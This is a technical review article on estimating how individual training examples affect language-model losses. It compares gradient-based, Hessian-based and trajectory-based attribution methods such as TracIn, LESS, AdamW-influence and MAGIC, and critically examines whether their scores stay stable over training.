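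learning rate × g(V) · g(x)

and a dot product is the same in either order. To first order, then, a step on x lowers the validation loss by as much as a step on the validation set lowers the loss on x. That makes it possible to estimate scores for a whole pool of examples at once:

1. Measure the model's loss on every example in the pool.
2. Train the model briefly on the validation set.
3. Measure the loss on every example again. The examples whose loss has fallen most get the highest scores.

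The paper's experiments used a pool of 36,864 examples and 1,024 validation texts. Scoring that pool directly would take about 37.7 million loss measurements on single texts, plus a training step for each example. One round of the reversed method takes about 74,000 measurements and one pass of training over the validation texts.

The reversed method can give the wrong score in the two-parameter model. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the validation loss moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.6). If the first example's loss is 2a, it falls by 0.20, which matches the first-order estimate rather than the true score of 0.18. With a learning rate of 0.6 and an example whose loss is 4b, the reversed method gives a score of 9.60, although a real step on that example would raise the validation loss by 1.92. The reversed method depends on the curvature of the example's loss instead of the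 curvature of the validation loss, so it can miss an overshoot. *Train on Validation* reduces this risk by using a tenth of the normal learning rate for the validation step.

The full method differs even more from the one-step score. It first trains the model on 4,096 random examples, repeats the test after each of four passes over them, and averages the results. It can also combine the per-token changes in three ways. One uses only the size of each change, not its direction, so an example can score highly because training on the validation set made the model worse at predicting it. That score may work for choosing data, but it doesn't estimate whether the example helps.

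The method was faster than LESS, an established alternative that compares stored gradients. Scoring and selection for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, took about two hours instead of four. For finding people's names in text, the method took 8 minutes instead of 46.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* also proves that one version of its scores approaches the classical influence formula, up to a constant factor, if training converges to a strict minimum. The paper calls that assumption unrealistic for fine-tuning, where a model usually has far more parameters than the data can determine, and gives a second proof for a simplified linear model. How closely the reversed scores match the direct ones for an ordinary language model therefore has to be measured.

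## Gradient estimates and how closely they match retraining

Exact one-step scoring takes a lot of computation, so most large-scale methods instead compare each example's gradient with the gradient of the validation loss. They differ mainly in how much of training they account for. Some use a single checkpoint, some adjust for the curvature of the loss, and some follow a small change in the parameters through every later step. Researchers test these methods by leaving out an example, replaying the run, and comparing the predicted change in loss with the actual change.

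### Comparing two gradients

The simplest method is the first-order estimate from the previous section, also called the gradient dot product:

learning rate × g(V) · g(x)

A researcher computes the validation gradient g(V) once and then needs only the gradient g(x) for each example. The estimate assumes that the step is small, that the optimizer is plain SGD, and that later training does not change the step's effect.

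A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, but a program can often avoid writing it out. In a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of parameters, the gradient is a sum over token positions. Each term is the product of the layer's input at that position and the gradient at its output. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can compute exact dot products between gradients from these two parts. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, the parts contain about 4.2 million numbers, while the full gradient contains 16.8 million. With long texts, using the full gradient can take less computation, because the shortcut compares every position in one text with every position in the other.

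TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up dot products over several checkpoints:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × g(V) · g(x)]

The total fall in validation loss over a run is the sum of the falls at each step, and each step's fall can be divided approximately among the examples in the batch according to the dot products of their gradients with the validation gradient. TracIn estimates each example's share of the total from saved checkpoints, assuming that each checkpoint represents the steps around it. Like the one-step score, it doesn't account for forgetting.

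LESS, from 2024, makes three changes. It replaces the example's raw gradient with the direction in which Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, would move the parameters. For each parameter, leaving out a correction for the first steps of a run, that direction is

m / (√v + ε), with m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g(x) and v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g(x)²

where m and v are the optimizer's running averages of gradients and squared gradients, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly they change, and ε is a tiny constant. LESS then uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts. And it shortens the vectors with a random projection, a multiplication by a fixed random matrix that roughly preserves angles and makes storage affordable. As Liu and colleagues explain, the projection has to come after the Adam formula, because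 the formula treats each parameter separately and the projection mixes them.

Cosine similarity prevents a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the ranking, but it can also give the top score to an example that barely changes the model. LESS, like TracIn, also does not account for what happens after the training step.

### Dividing by curvature

The influence function that Koh and Liang tested multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Inverting the Hessian exactly takes on the order of p³ operations for a model with p parameters, which is impossible for a language model. Researchers use several approximations:

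- Iterative solvers, such as conjugate gradient and LiSSA, compute the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without ever forming the matrix.
- The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the part of the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the model's outputs. Bae and colleagues note that this part can't be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of cross-entropy. Any amount of damping is then enough to make the matrix invertible.
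- K-FAC treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that means two matrices with 16.8 million entries each, where the exact one would have about 280 trillion. EK-FAC adds a better estimate of how strong the curvature is in each direction.
- DataInf swaps the order of two operations, averaging many simple inverses where the exact formula inverts an average. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that its error is lower when there are few parameters, so it suits LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

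All four still assume that the model is near a minimum, and none takes account of when the model saw the example.

### Which layers to use

Even one gradient per example is a lot of data for a large model, so researchers often use only some of its layers. They disagree about which. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended the word embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers at the model's input. Their argument was about cancellation. Two examples can have large, opposite gradients for the same parameter, so training barely moves it, and yet the parameter contributes heavily to both examples' scores. They measured this for each layer as

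cancellation = (sum of the lengths of the examples' gradients) / (length of the layer's actual change)

and argued for ignoring parameters with high cancellation.

This argument seems weak if the goal is to estimate what happens without one example. Suppose one example pushes a parameter up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5. The parameter doesn't move, but removing either example would let the other move it by 5, so both should get large scores.

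Vitel and Chhabra tested the claim on four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and eight language-understanding datasets. They added noise to the training data, fine-tuned a model, scored the examples using different parts of the network, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and trained again, with ten seeds for each configuration. Cancellation did not reliably predict which layers work for scoring. The middle attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, worked best.

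They also changed how scores from different layers are combined. In an ordinary average, one layer with large scores can outweigh the rest, and opposite scores can cancel. Converting each layer's scores to ranks before adding them often gave better accuracy after filtering. So did a voting scheme in which each layer and validation example votes against the training examples with the lowest scores.

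These experiments are about finding corrupted examples, which isn't the same as predicting the effect of removing one. To first order, the change in validation loss is a sum over all the parameters, so leaving out layers omits part of it, and using ranks instead of scores discards its size. Scores from a few layers could still be better for finding bad labels if the other layers mostly add noise.

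### Carrying a change through later steps

SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect by following a change to the end of the run. Suppose an experimenter leaves example x out of the training step at time s. The parameters then differ from those of the original run by

d = learning rate × g(x)

divided by the batch size if the optimizer averages over the batch. At the next step, both runs train on the same batch, but their gradients differ by about H × d, where H is the Hessian. After that step the difference is

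d − learning rate × H × d = (I − learning rate × H) × d

The same thing happens at every later step. The estimated effect on the final validation loss is therefore

g(V) · (I − η H)ₗₐₛₜ × … × (I − η H)ₛ₊₁ × η g(x)

where η is the learning rate at each step and g(V) comes from the finished model. If the curvature in some direction is high, later training quickly corrects the change. If it is low, the change lasts. And if the learning rate times the curvature is more than 2, each step makes the change larger.

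The simpler estimates can be derived from this formula. Replacing every factor with the identity matrix I gives a gradient dot product. The inverse Hessian appears if the model sees the example at every step of an endless run with constant curvature. For example, with a curvature of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the successive contributions add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, the inverse of the curvature.

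The two-parameter model from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. The training loss is at its minimum, with a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. The validation gradient is (1, 4) and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Example's gradient | Dot product × learning rate | Cosine similarity | Inverse Hessian | SGD-influence, ten more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
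| P: (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.070 |
| Q: (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| R: (0.1, 0.4) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The four estimates rank the three examples in four different orders. Q has the largest immediate effect, but ten more steps almost erase it because the curvature in its direction is high.

A product of thousands of Hessians is infeasible to compute for a real network. Wang, Song and colleagues made the calculation practical by approximating each Hessian with products of the examples' gradients and working backward from the end of the training run, so one pass covers every example.

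### Why AdamW needs its own formula

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how far such estimates are from actual replays. They divide the error into three kinds:

- Config-level error arises when the formula doesn't match the way the model trained, for example because it assumes a different optimizer or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm-level error comes from the approximations in the method, above all from treating the model's response to a change as a straight line.
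- System-level error comes from rounding and from the fact that graphics processors don't always give identical results. It was relatively small.

The main source of error in the training configuration is the optimizer, because SGD-influence assumes SGD even if the model was trained with AdamW. The derivation above relies on the fact that, under SGD, leaving an example out of a batch shifts the parameters by a multiple of that example's gradient.

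AdamW breaks the equivalence because it divides by √v, which also depends on the gradient. On the first step of a run, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient. If example x supplies half of the batch's gradient for some parameter, then without x that parameter would move half as far under the SGD formula, but just as far as before under AdamW. Removing x still changes m and v, so it affects later steps.

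Deng and colleagues therefore make their change to the gradient instead of the parameters. Their method, AdamW-influence, tracks the resulting differences in the parameters, in m and in v, and updates all three together at every step. It needs about three times as much computation and working memory as the efficient version of SGD-influence. For all but the smallest network, they tracked only a random subset of the parameters, and for the language models they averaged the scores from ten such subsets.

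### Agreement with replays

They tested both formulas on four models trained with AdamW. Two were small image classifiers, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, which they trained for one pass over 4,992 handwritten digits. They also trained GPT-2 for three passes over 512 blocks of Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B for one pass over 512 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each classifier they removed 200 training examples one at a time, and for each language model 50. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the measured effects:

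| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Perceptron | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, but a large relative gain can leave a weak correlation. The largest gain, 500%, was for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, where the correlation still reached only 0.09. The gains for GPT-2 are more useful because they turn a weak ranking into a fairly good one.

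When Deng and colleagues trained the classifiers with SGD, the result reversed. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.71 for the perceptron and 0.81 for the convolutional network, while AdamW-influence fell below 0.05 for both. So AdamW-influence is better when the model was trained with AdamW, not in general. Neither formula describes Muon, which is a problem when scoring examples for a model trained with it.

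The runs were also very short, at about 48 steps for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. The Llama warm-up was set to 100 steps, so the learning rate apparently never reached the values in the table.

### Why errors grow with the learning rate and the remaining steps

With the optimizer corrected, nearly all the remaining error in the perceptron experiment came from estimating how the final parameters would change. The method assumes that the gradient changes linearly with the parameters, which is only approximately true.

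Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training gradient is θ³. Let θ be 1 and the learning rate 0.1. If leaving out an example has shifted θ by 0.2, the true difference after one more step is 0.1272, while the linear formula gives 0.14. If the shift is 0.1, the true difference is 0.0669 and the formula gives 0.07. Halving the shift cuts the error to about a quarter, from 0.0128 to 0.0031.

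For AdamW, Deng and colleagues derive an approximate expression for the error that each step adds to a parameter:

learning rate × [(length of d)² / √v + (H × d)² / v]

Here d is the estimated difference between the two runs so far, and the second term uses the entry of H × d for that parameter. Both terms grow with the square of the difference, which starts out proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate throughout the run therefore cuts the error from one step about eightfold but only halves the effect under study.

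The errors then accumulate over the remaining training steps. An example from the start of a run has many steps left and one from the last few has almost none, which is why estimates over a short horizon are close to exact. In the digit experiments, the estimates ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of the run at all three learning rates, even when they ranked them poorly at the start.

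The GPT-2 results show the combined effect of learning rate and number of steps. With 512 blocks of 256 tokens, AdamW-influence had a correlation of 0.67 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 0.81 at 10⁻⁵. Doubling the number of blocks, and so the number of steps, halved the correlation at the higher rate to 0.33 but lowered it only slightly at the lower rate, to 0.79.

The perceptron's highest correlation, 0.95, came at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It trained for 78 steps, and AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so no parameter could have moved by much more than 0.0001. The estimates are best when training hardly changes the model, which is not what people want from training.

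A researcher could use the error expression to see which scores not to trust. It can be computed during the original run, without any replays. In four settings with 4,992 examples each, its correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

### How far to look ahead

In data selection, the length of the horizon becomes a choice. Deng and colleagues describe a selection method with an adjustable horizon of K steps:

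1. Draw a batch of candidate examples.
2. Estimate how each candidate would change the parameters K steps after the current update.
3. Take the dot product of that change with the current validation gradient.
4. Train on the candidates with the best scores and discard the others.

The score covers the immediate training step and the K steps after it. The developer cares about the example's effect on the finished model, and measuring that effect requires K to equal the number of remaining steps, but the estimate is accurate only when K is small.

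The best horizon K depends on the learning rate. Of the values tried for the perceptron (2, 5, 10 and 25), K = 5 gave the lowest test error at a learning rate of 10⁻², K = 10 at 10⁻³, and K = 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the largest value tried, the best horizon at 10⁻⁴ may be longer. The Llama 3.2-1B experiments used K = 2.

They compared this online selection with an offline version, which scores all the examples after a complete run and then trains a new model on the best ones. The largest comparison used 1% of the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, with multilingual questions as the target task. The table shows perplexity on the test questions, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

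| Method | Full fine-tuning, 50% kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.15 | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.03 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

Selecting data with online AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in all four columns, but when the methods kept 80% of the data, its lead over the next best was smaller than the reported spread between runs. With half the data and full fine-tuning, online and offline selection differed by about 0.04 in loss.

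Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage over offline selection to the error that builds up over a long horizon. That is plausible, but offline scores are also at a disadvantage because they describe the run that produced them, and a model trained on the selected half of the data follows a different path. The comparison also has no baseline without selection, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show that any of them helps. Liu and colleagues included such a baseline in a similar experiment that scored examples using only the immediate dot product. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on all of the Alpaca data gave a perplexity of 6.31 on dialogue summaries. Dropping the worst half of each batch, ranked separately for each layer, gave 5.11.

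### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* takes a more direct approach. It gives every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal, and treats the final model's loss as a function of all the weights. It then computes the exact derivative of that function by working backward through the run:

1. Start with the gradient of the validation loss at the finished model.
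2. Go back one training step, and compute how much the weight of each example in that batch contributed.
3. Convert the gradient into one for the state of the model and optimizer before the step.
4. Repeat until the beginning of the run.

Differentiating the updates that the optimizer actually made handles AdamW without a special derivation and avoids approximating the Hessian. But even an exact derivative gives only the slope where the training example has a weight of 1, so predicting the effect of removing the example completely still requires extrapolating linearly to a weight of 0.

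The backward pass needs the model's state before every training step, and storing all of these states would take far too much space. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves a few states and recomputes the others. For a run of T steps, it takes about T + T log T steps of computation and stores about log T states. In practice, *MAGIC* takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

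That much compute covers one number, such as the loss on one test text, so attributing the losses on a thousand texts separately would take a thousand passes. But a mean validation loss is also one number, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single pass can cover any weighted sum of losses. In principle, one pass could therefore score every example in a run against a whole validation set. For the MATES run, which took four days to train, this would take 12 to 20 days, compared with about 93 days for direct one-step scores at a single checkpoint. For separate scores on many test texts, Chen and colleagues developed two methods that choose a small number of combinations to measure and estimate the rest.

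In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the images and did no better than chance on Gemma. The predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data grew toward 20%. These figures are for groups of examples, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of a single example's score.

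Liu and colleagues did test single examples. They trained three models for 16 AdamW steps on 512 short texts, removed 50 of the texts one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in loss on 64 validation texts with several estimates. SOURCE is a cheaper approximation that divides the run into segments, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients at the finished model. The table gives the correlation, with the computing time in seconds for all 64 validation texts:

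| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.85 (1,137) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled parameters | 0.76 (28) | 0.64 (103) | 0.63 (170) |
| *MAGIC* | 0.83 (1,265) | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (846) | 0.28 (28,026) | too large for disk |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17) | 0.43 (447) | 0.40 (3,444) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34) | 0.33 (289) | 0.37 (368) |

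For GPT-2, the exact derivative did no better than AdamW-influence. Both probably fall short of a perfect score because of the straight-line extrapolation or rounding error in tiny differences in loss. Sampling a small share of the parameters kept most of the accuracy with about one fortieth of the computation. Correlations were lower for the larger models, possibly because their effects are harder to estimate, but the sample was also a smaller fraction of their parameters.

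Accuracy over 16 steps is weak evidence of accuracy over a full pretraining run. *MAGIC* requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the data lead to only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training setups aren't smooth in this sense. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but this ignores all earlier training data.

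Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that the method can still fail over a full training run. They trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. In the backward pass, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance with twelve retrained models per seed.

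Scores matched retraining much better over short windows. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues resumed training from four checkpoints and computed scores over only the next 100 steps. When they removed random sets of 1% of the text blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, the median correlation was 0.86 in one window and 0.99 in the other three. In the smaller model, with a smaller batch, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100-step windows, but fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400.

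On the same test, the gradient dot product at the start of the window correlated only weakly with the retraining results, between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.13 and 0.21 in two windows of the larger one. This gives some reason to doubt one-step scores, because the dot product is their first-order form and it barely predicted the effect of data 100 steps later. It isn't a direct test of those scores, since the dot product ignores AdamW and overshooting.

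Even the accurate scores were specific to their own run. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, and the correlations between the rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. The kind of text with extreme scores did carry over. Worked arithmetic problems and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, although the individual blocks changed between runs.

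## Whether scores last over training, and why extreme ones seem to

Scores take a lot of compute to calculate, so anyone who computes them at one checkpoint will want to use them for a long stretch of later training. That works only if the examples that help the model now would also help it tens of billions of tokens later. Scores from two checkpoints can disagree because the model has changed and the examples have different effects on it, which is drift, or because the scores are noisy and would disagree even if the model had barely changed.

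### Agreement between checkpoints

Xing and colleagues scored the same 20,000 code samples at five checkpoints of their model and computed the Spearman correlation for each pair. These are the correlations that they discuss, along with a simple curve for comparison:

| Checkpoints, in billions of tokens | Growth in training data | Correlation | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 2 times | 0.56 | 0.56 |
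| 20 and 60 | 3 times | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 20 and 80 | 4 times | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 20 and 100 | 5 times | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 60 and 80 | 1.33 times | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 80 and 100 | 1.25 times | 0.69 | 0.83 |

They conclude that the kind of data that helps the model changes during training and then stabilizes as the parameters converge. Three of the pairs are 20 billion tokens apart, and their correlations rise over the run, from 0.56 to 0.60 to 0.69. But going from 20 to 40 billion tokens doubles the data the model has seen, while going from 80 to 100 billion adds only a quarter. If the change in scores depends on the proportional growth in training data, the correlations would rise like this even without stabilization.

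The cleanest check would be to compare pairs with equal growth, such as 20–40 and 40–80 billion tokens, but Xing and colleagues do not discuss the 40–80 pair. The curve in the table, which is the growth in data raised to the power −0.84, allows a rougher check. It fits the four pairs that start at 20 billion tokens to within about 0.03, but for the two late pairs it gives 0.79 and 0.83, well above the measured values. So if anything, late scores look less stable than early ones for the same proportional growth.

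The curve is only approximate, because it approaches a correlation of 1 as the two checkpoints get closer together, while correlations between noisy scores stay below 1. Still, the late correlations are no higher than expected from the early pattern, so they are weak evidence that the scores stabilize.

They do support a narrower claim, that training on another 20 billion tokens changes the ranking less late in the run than early. That helps a developer who rescores the data every 20 billion tokens, but is little help to one who scores the data at 100 billion tokens and trains to a trillion. Over that tenfold increase, the curve would give a correlation of about 0.14, although this extrapolates far beyond the data.

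The learning rate was constant for most of the run, which is another reason to doubt that the parameters had converged. But the schedule ends with a decay, and if that decay began before the last checkpoint, smaller steps may account for part of the 0.69.

### Why extreme scores look more consistent

Xing and colleagues then looked at whether individual samples stay helpful or harmful, rather than at the whole ranking. They measured the share of samples harmful at one checkpoint that were also harmful at a later one. Between the checkpoints at 20 and 100 billion tokens, this share was 0.69 when "harmful" meant a score below the mean, and 0.88 when it meant a score at least half a standard deviation below the mean. For helpful samples, the stricter threshold raised the share less, from 0.68 to 0.73 between the checkpoints at 40 and 100 billion tokens. Xing and colleagues conclude that extreme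 samples, especially harmful ones, have more consistent effects, and suggest removing samples that are harmful throughout training.

The figure of 0.88 is uncertain because Xing and colleagues also give 79% for what appears to be the same comparison. They don't define what counts as harmful at the later checkpoint, except to say that the samples are "also identified as negative". The later score might have to be only below the mean, or half a standard deviation below it. They might also have left out samples whose later scores fell between the two cutoffs.

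The definition matters because agreement rises with the size of the score whenever two sets of scores are positively correlated, even if no sample is special. A later score can be thought of as a fraction of the earlier score plus an unrelated change. The farther a sample starts from the mean, the larger the change it needs to cross it.

A calculation with normally distributed scores shows how large the effect could be. If the correlation is ρ, a sample that starts x standard deviations from the mean ends up on the same side with probability

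Φ(ρx / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table is only an illustration, since real scores needn't be normal. It gives the agreement for a correlation of 0.26, the measured value for 20 and 100 billion tokens, and for 0.56, which is the value that would produce the reported 0.69 at the mean:

| Earlier score | Later score counts as agreeing if it is | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.56 |
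|---|---|---|---|
| Any | on the same side of the mean | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 standard deviations out | on the same side of the mean | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2 standard deviations out | on the same side of the mean | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| At least 0.5 out | on the same side of the mean | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| At least 0.5 out | at least 0.5 out on the same side | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| At least 0.5 out | at least 0.5 out on the same side, ignoring later scores within 0.5 of the mean | 0.67 | 0.85 |

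Agreement for the harmful samples is higher than a correlation of 0.26 predicts under every definition. The excess is already present at the mean, where the calculation gives 0.58 and Xing and colleagues report 0.69. If the correlation is raised to 0.56 to match that figure, most of the excess further out disappears. The table then gives 0.77 or 0.85 under two of the definitions, close to the reported 0.79 and 0.88. So the rise in agreement with distance from the mean is roughly what an ordinary correlation would produce. This doesn't explain why agreement at the mean is so high when the rank correlation is only 0.26.

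The two results may come from different sets of scores. Averaging a sample's scores over seven tasks removes some noise, so averaged scores could agree more closely than the correlation for a typical single task suggests. "Harmful" at the later checkpoint may also have meant a score below zero. On DS-1000, one of the Python tasks, the mean score was typically about 0.2 standard deviations below zero, which would make about 58% of the samples harmful. With a correlation of 0.26, agreement on samples below the mean would then be 0.66, close to the reported figure. But agreement on helpful samples would be only 0.50, and even a correlation of 0.6 would raise it to 0.62, below the reported 0.68.

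### Files that are always harmful

If agreement at the extremes really exceeds what the normal calculation predicts, the scores are more closely related there than in the middle. Corrupted files could cause this. A file of scrambled characters might harm the model at every stage, whereas a useful file stops helping once the model has learned its contents. This would also explain why scores agreed more for harmful samples than for helpful ones, even though the reported comparison for harmful samples spans more training.

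A cutoff of half a standard deviation is poor at detecting such files. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 files are corrupted and always score 2.5 standard deviations below the average of the others, whose scores at the two checkpoints are unrelated. Of the files at least half a standard deviation below the overall mean at the first checkpoint, about 38% are that low at the second. Without any corrupted files, normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.26 give 42%. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, the figures are about 85% with the corrupted files and about 8% for the normally distributed scores. Agreement far out in the tail would therefore distinguish the two explanations much better.

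Overshooting could also make some scores negative at every checkpoint, since it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gradient's length. Suppose a file's first-order effect is +0.0004 at one checkpoint and −0.0004 at another, and the penalty is 0.0010 at both. The scores are −0.0006 and −0.0014, so the file looks consistently harmful even though its first-order effect has changed sign. With a tenth of the learning rate, the first-order effects shrink tenfold and the penalty shrinks a hundredfold. The scores become +0.00003 and −0.00005, and the change of sign is visible.

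A sample that scores badly only because its gradient is large may do no harm as part of a large batch, so the advice to remove consistently harmful samples may not apply to it. Rescoring the samples with the most harmful scores at a smaller learning rate would show how many score badly only for this reason, and reading them would show how many are corrupted.

### Keeping a sign and keeping a rank

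An example can go on helping the model and still lose its place in the ranking. Yu and colleagues give four cases from their model with 1 billion parameters, for which they scored 80,000 random web texts at different checkpoints. Ranks start at 0, the most helpful:

| Text | Rank near the top | Rank at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A story about David and Jonathan | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 |
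| A Wikipedia account of a football season | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 |
| Material on teaching critical thinking | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 |
| A page on telescopic forklift training | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 |

They interpret these as a progression from simple narrative to factual knowledge, then academic text, and finally rare topics, but four hand-picked texts can't establish that. The forklift page is rambling web copy, and it isn't obvious that a model would need a certain level of knowledge to benefit from it.

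The falls are also less dramatic than they look. A text ranked 6,376th is still in the top 8%, and the football article is in the top 29%. Any text that ranks first out of 80,000 probably does so partly because of luck or the particular state of the model. If scores were normally distributed, the top one would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.26, its expected score at the other checkpoint would be only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, or a rank of about 10,500.

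The ranks are therefore consistent with lasting but much smaller benefits. That may be good enough for a developer who only wants to discard the worst data, but training on the best 1% requires the ranking to last. Yu and colleagues followed three texts forward, and two had left the top 1% after 10,000 steps. They also found that a model trained to predict scores from one fixed checkpoint never reached a correlation of 0.5 with the scores measured during the run, although part of that shortfall is prediction error.

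### Which kinds of text matter when

Kinds of text may follow a more regular pattern than individual examples. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for one without using a validation set. They score a training step by how much closer it brings the model to the parameters it will have at the end of the run:

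score of a step = (squared distance to the final parameters before the step) − (squared distance after it)

Suppose a model's two parameters are now at (0, 0) and will finish training at (3, 4). The squared distance to the final point is 25. A step to (1, 0) reduces it to 20, so the step scores 5. A step to (−1, 0) increases it to 32, so that step scores −7.

To divide the score of a step among the examples in the batch, they use

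2u · (final parameters − current parameters) − u · U

where u is the change due to one example and U is the change due to the whole batch. An example scores highly if it moves the model toward its final state, and loses some of that score if the rest of the batch pushes the same way. The scores of the examples add up exactly to the score of the batch.

Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 training runs, each with 154 public checkpoints. Six are Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other twelve are PolyPythia runs, which repeat the training of two of the smaller models with different starting parameters, data orders or both.

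For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the sample included 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas in each interval between checkpoints, so that common subjects wouldn't dominate. In the first half of training, science and computing made up a large part of the lowest-scoring 5%. Later, their share of that group fell and literature's rose. Among the highest-scoring 5%, the share of science and technology tended to grow as training went on.

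Difficult text was most valuable in the middle of the run. Among five equal groups of examples, sorted by how poorly the largest Pythia model predicted them, the hardest group's share of the total score rose from about 20% to 25% in the middle and then fell back. The share of examples with negative scores stayed at or below about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps, but reached 8–10% near the end.

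The shift from literature to science and technology is less general than the number of runs suggests. Among the lowest-scoring examples, the four larger Pythia models showed it, but in the two smallest the share of science and technology increased toward the end. Among the highest-scoring examples, the direction of change was not the same across all six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly. This is possible, but hard to distinguish from small models simply behaving differently. Repeating a run with other starting parameters changed little, and changing the order of the data changed somewhat more. One PolyPythia run looked quite different, but its training had failed.

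The scores are also approximate, because public releases don't include the parameters at every step. Nishida and colleagues treat every example between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the first one, and they substitute the total change in the model's parameters between the checkpoints for U. To test this, they retrained the smallest Pythia model over three intervals of 1,000 steps, saved every intermediate state, and compared the approximate scores with the exact ones. The Spearman correlation was 0.59 for the interval starting at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. The approximation is therefore weakest in early training, one of the two periods they want to compare. Both versions of the score assume plain SGD, although the models were trained with an Adam-type optimizer, so the test doesn't measure the error from that assumption.

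A further difficulty is that the score depends on the chosen destination. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, Nishida and colleagues replaced the final parameters, from step 143,000, with those of earlier checkpoints. They averaged the correlation with the original scores over five intervals of training, which began at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000:

| Destination | Average correlation with original scores |
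|---|---|
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.57 |
| Step 70,000 | −0.17 |
| Step 30,000 | −0.55 |

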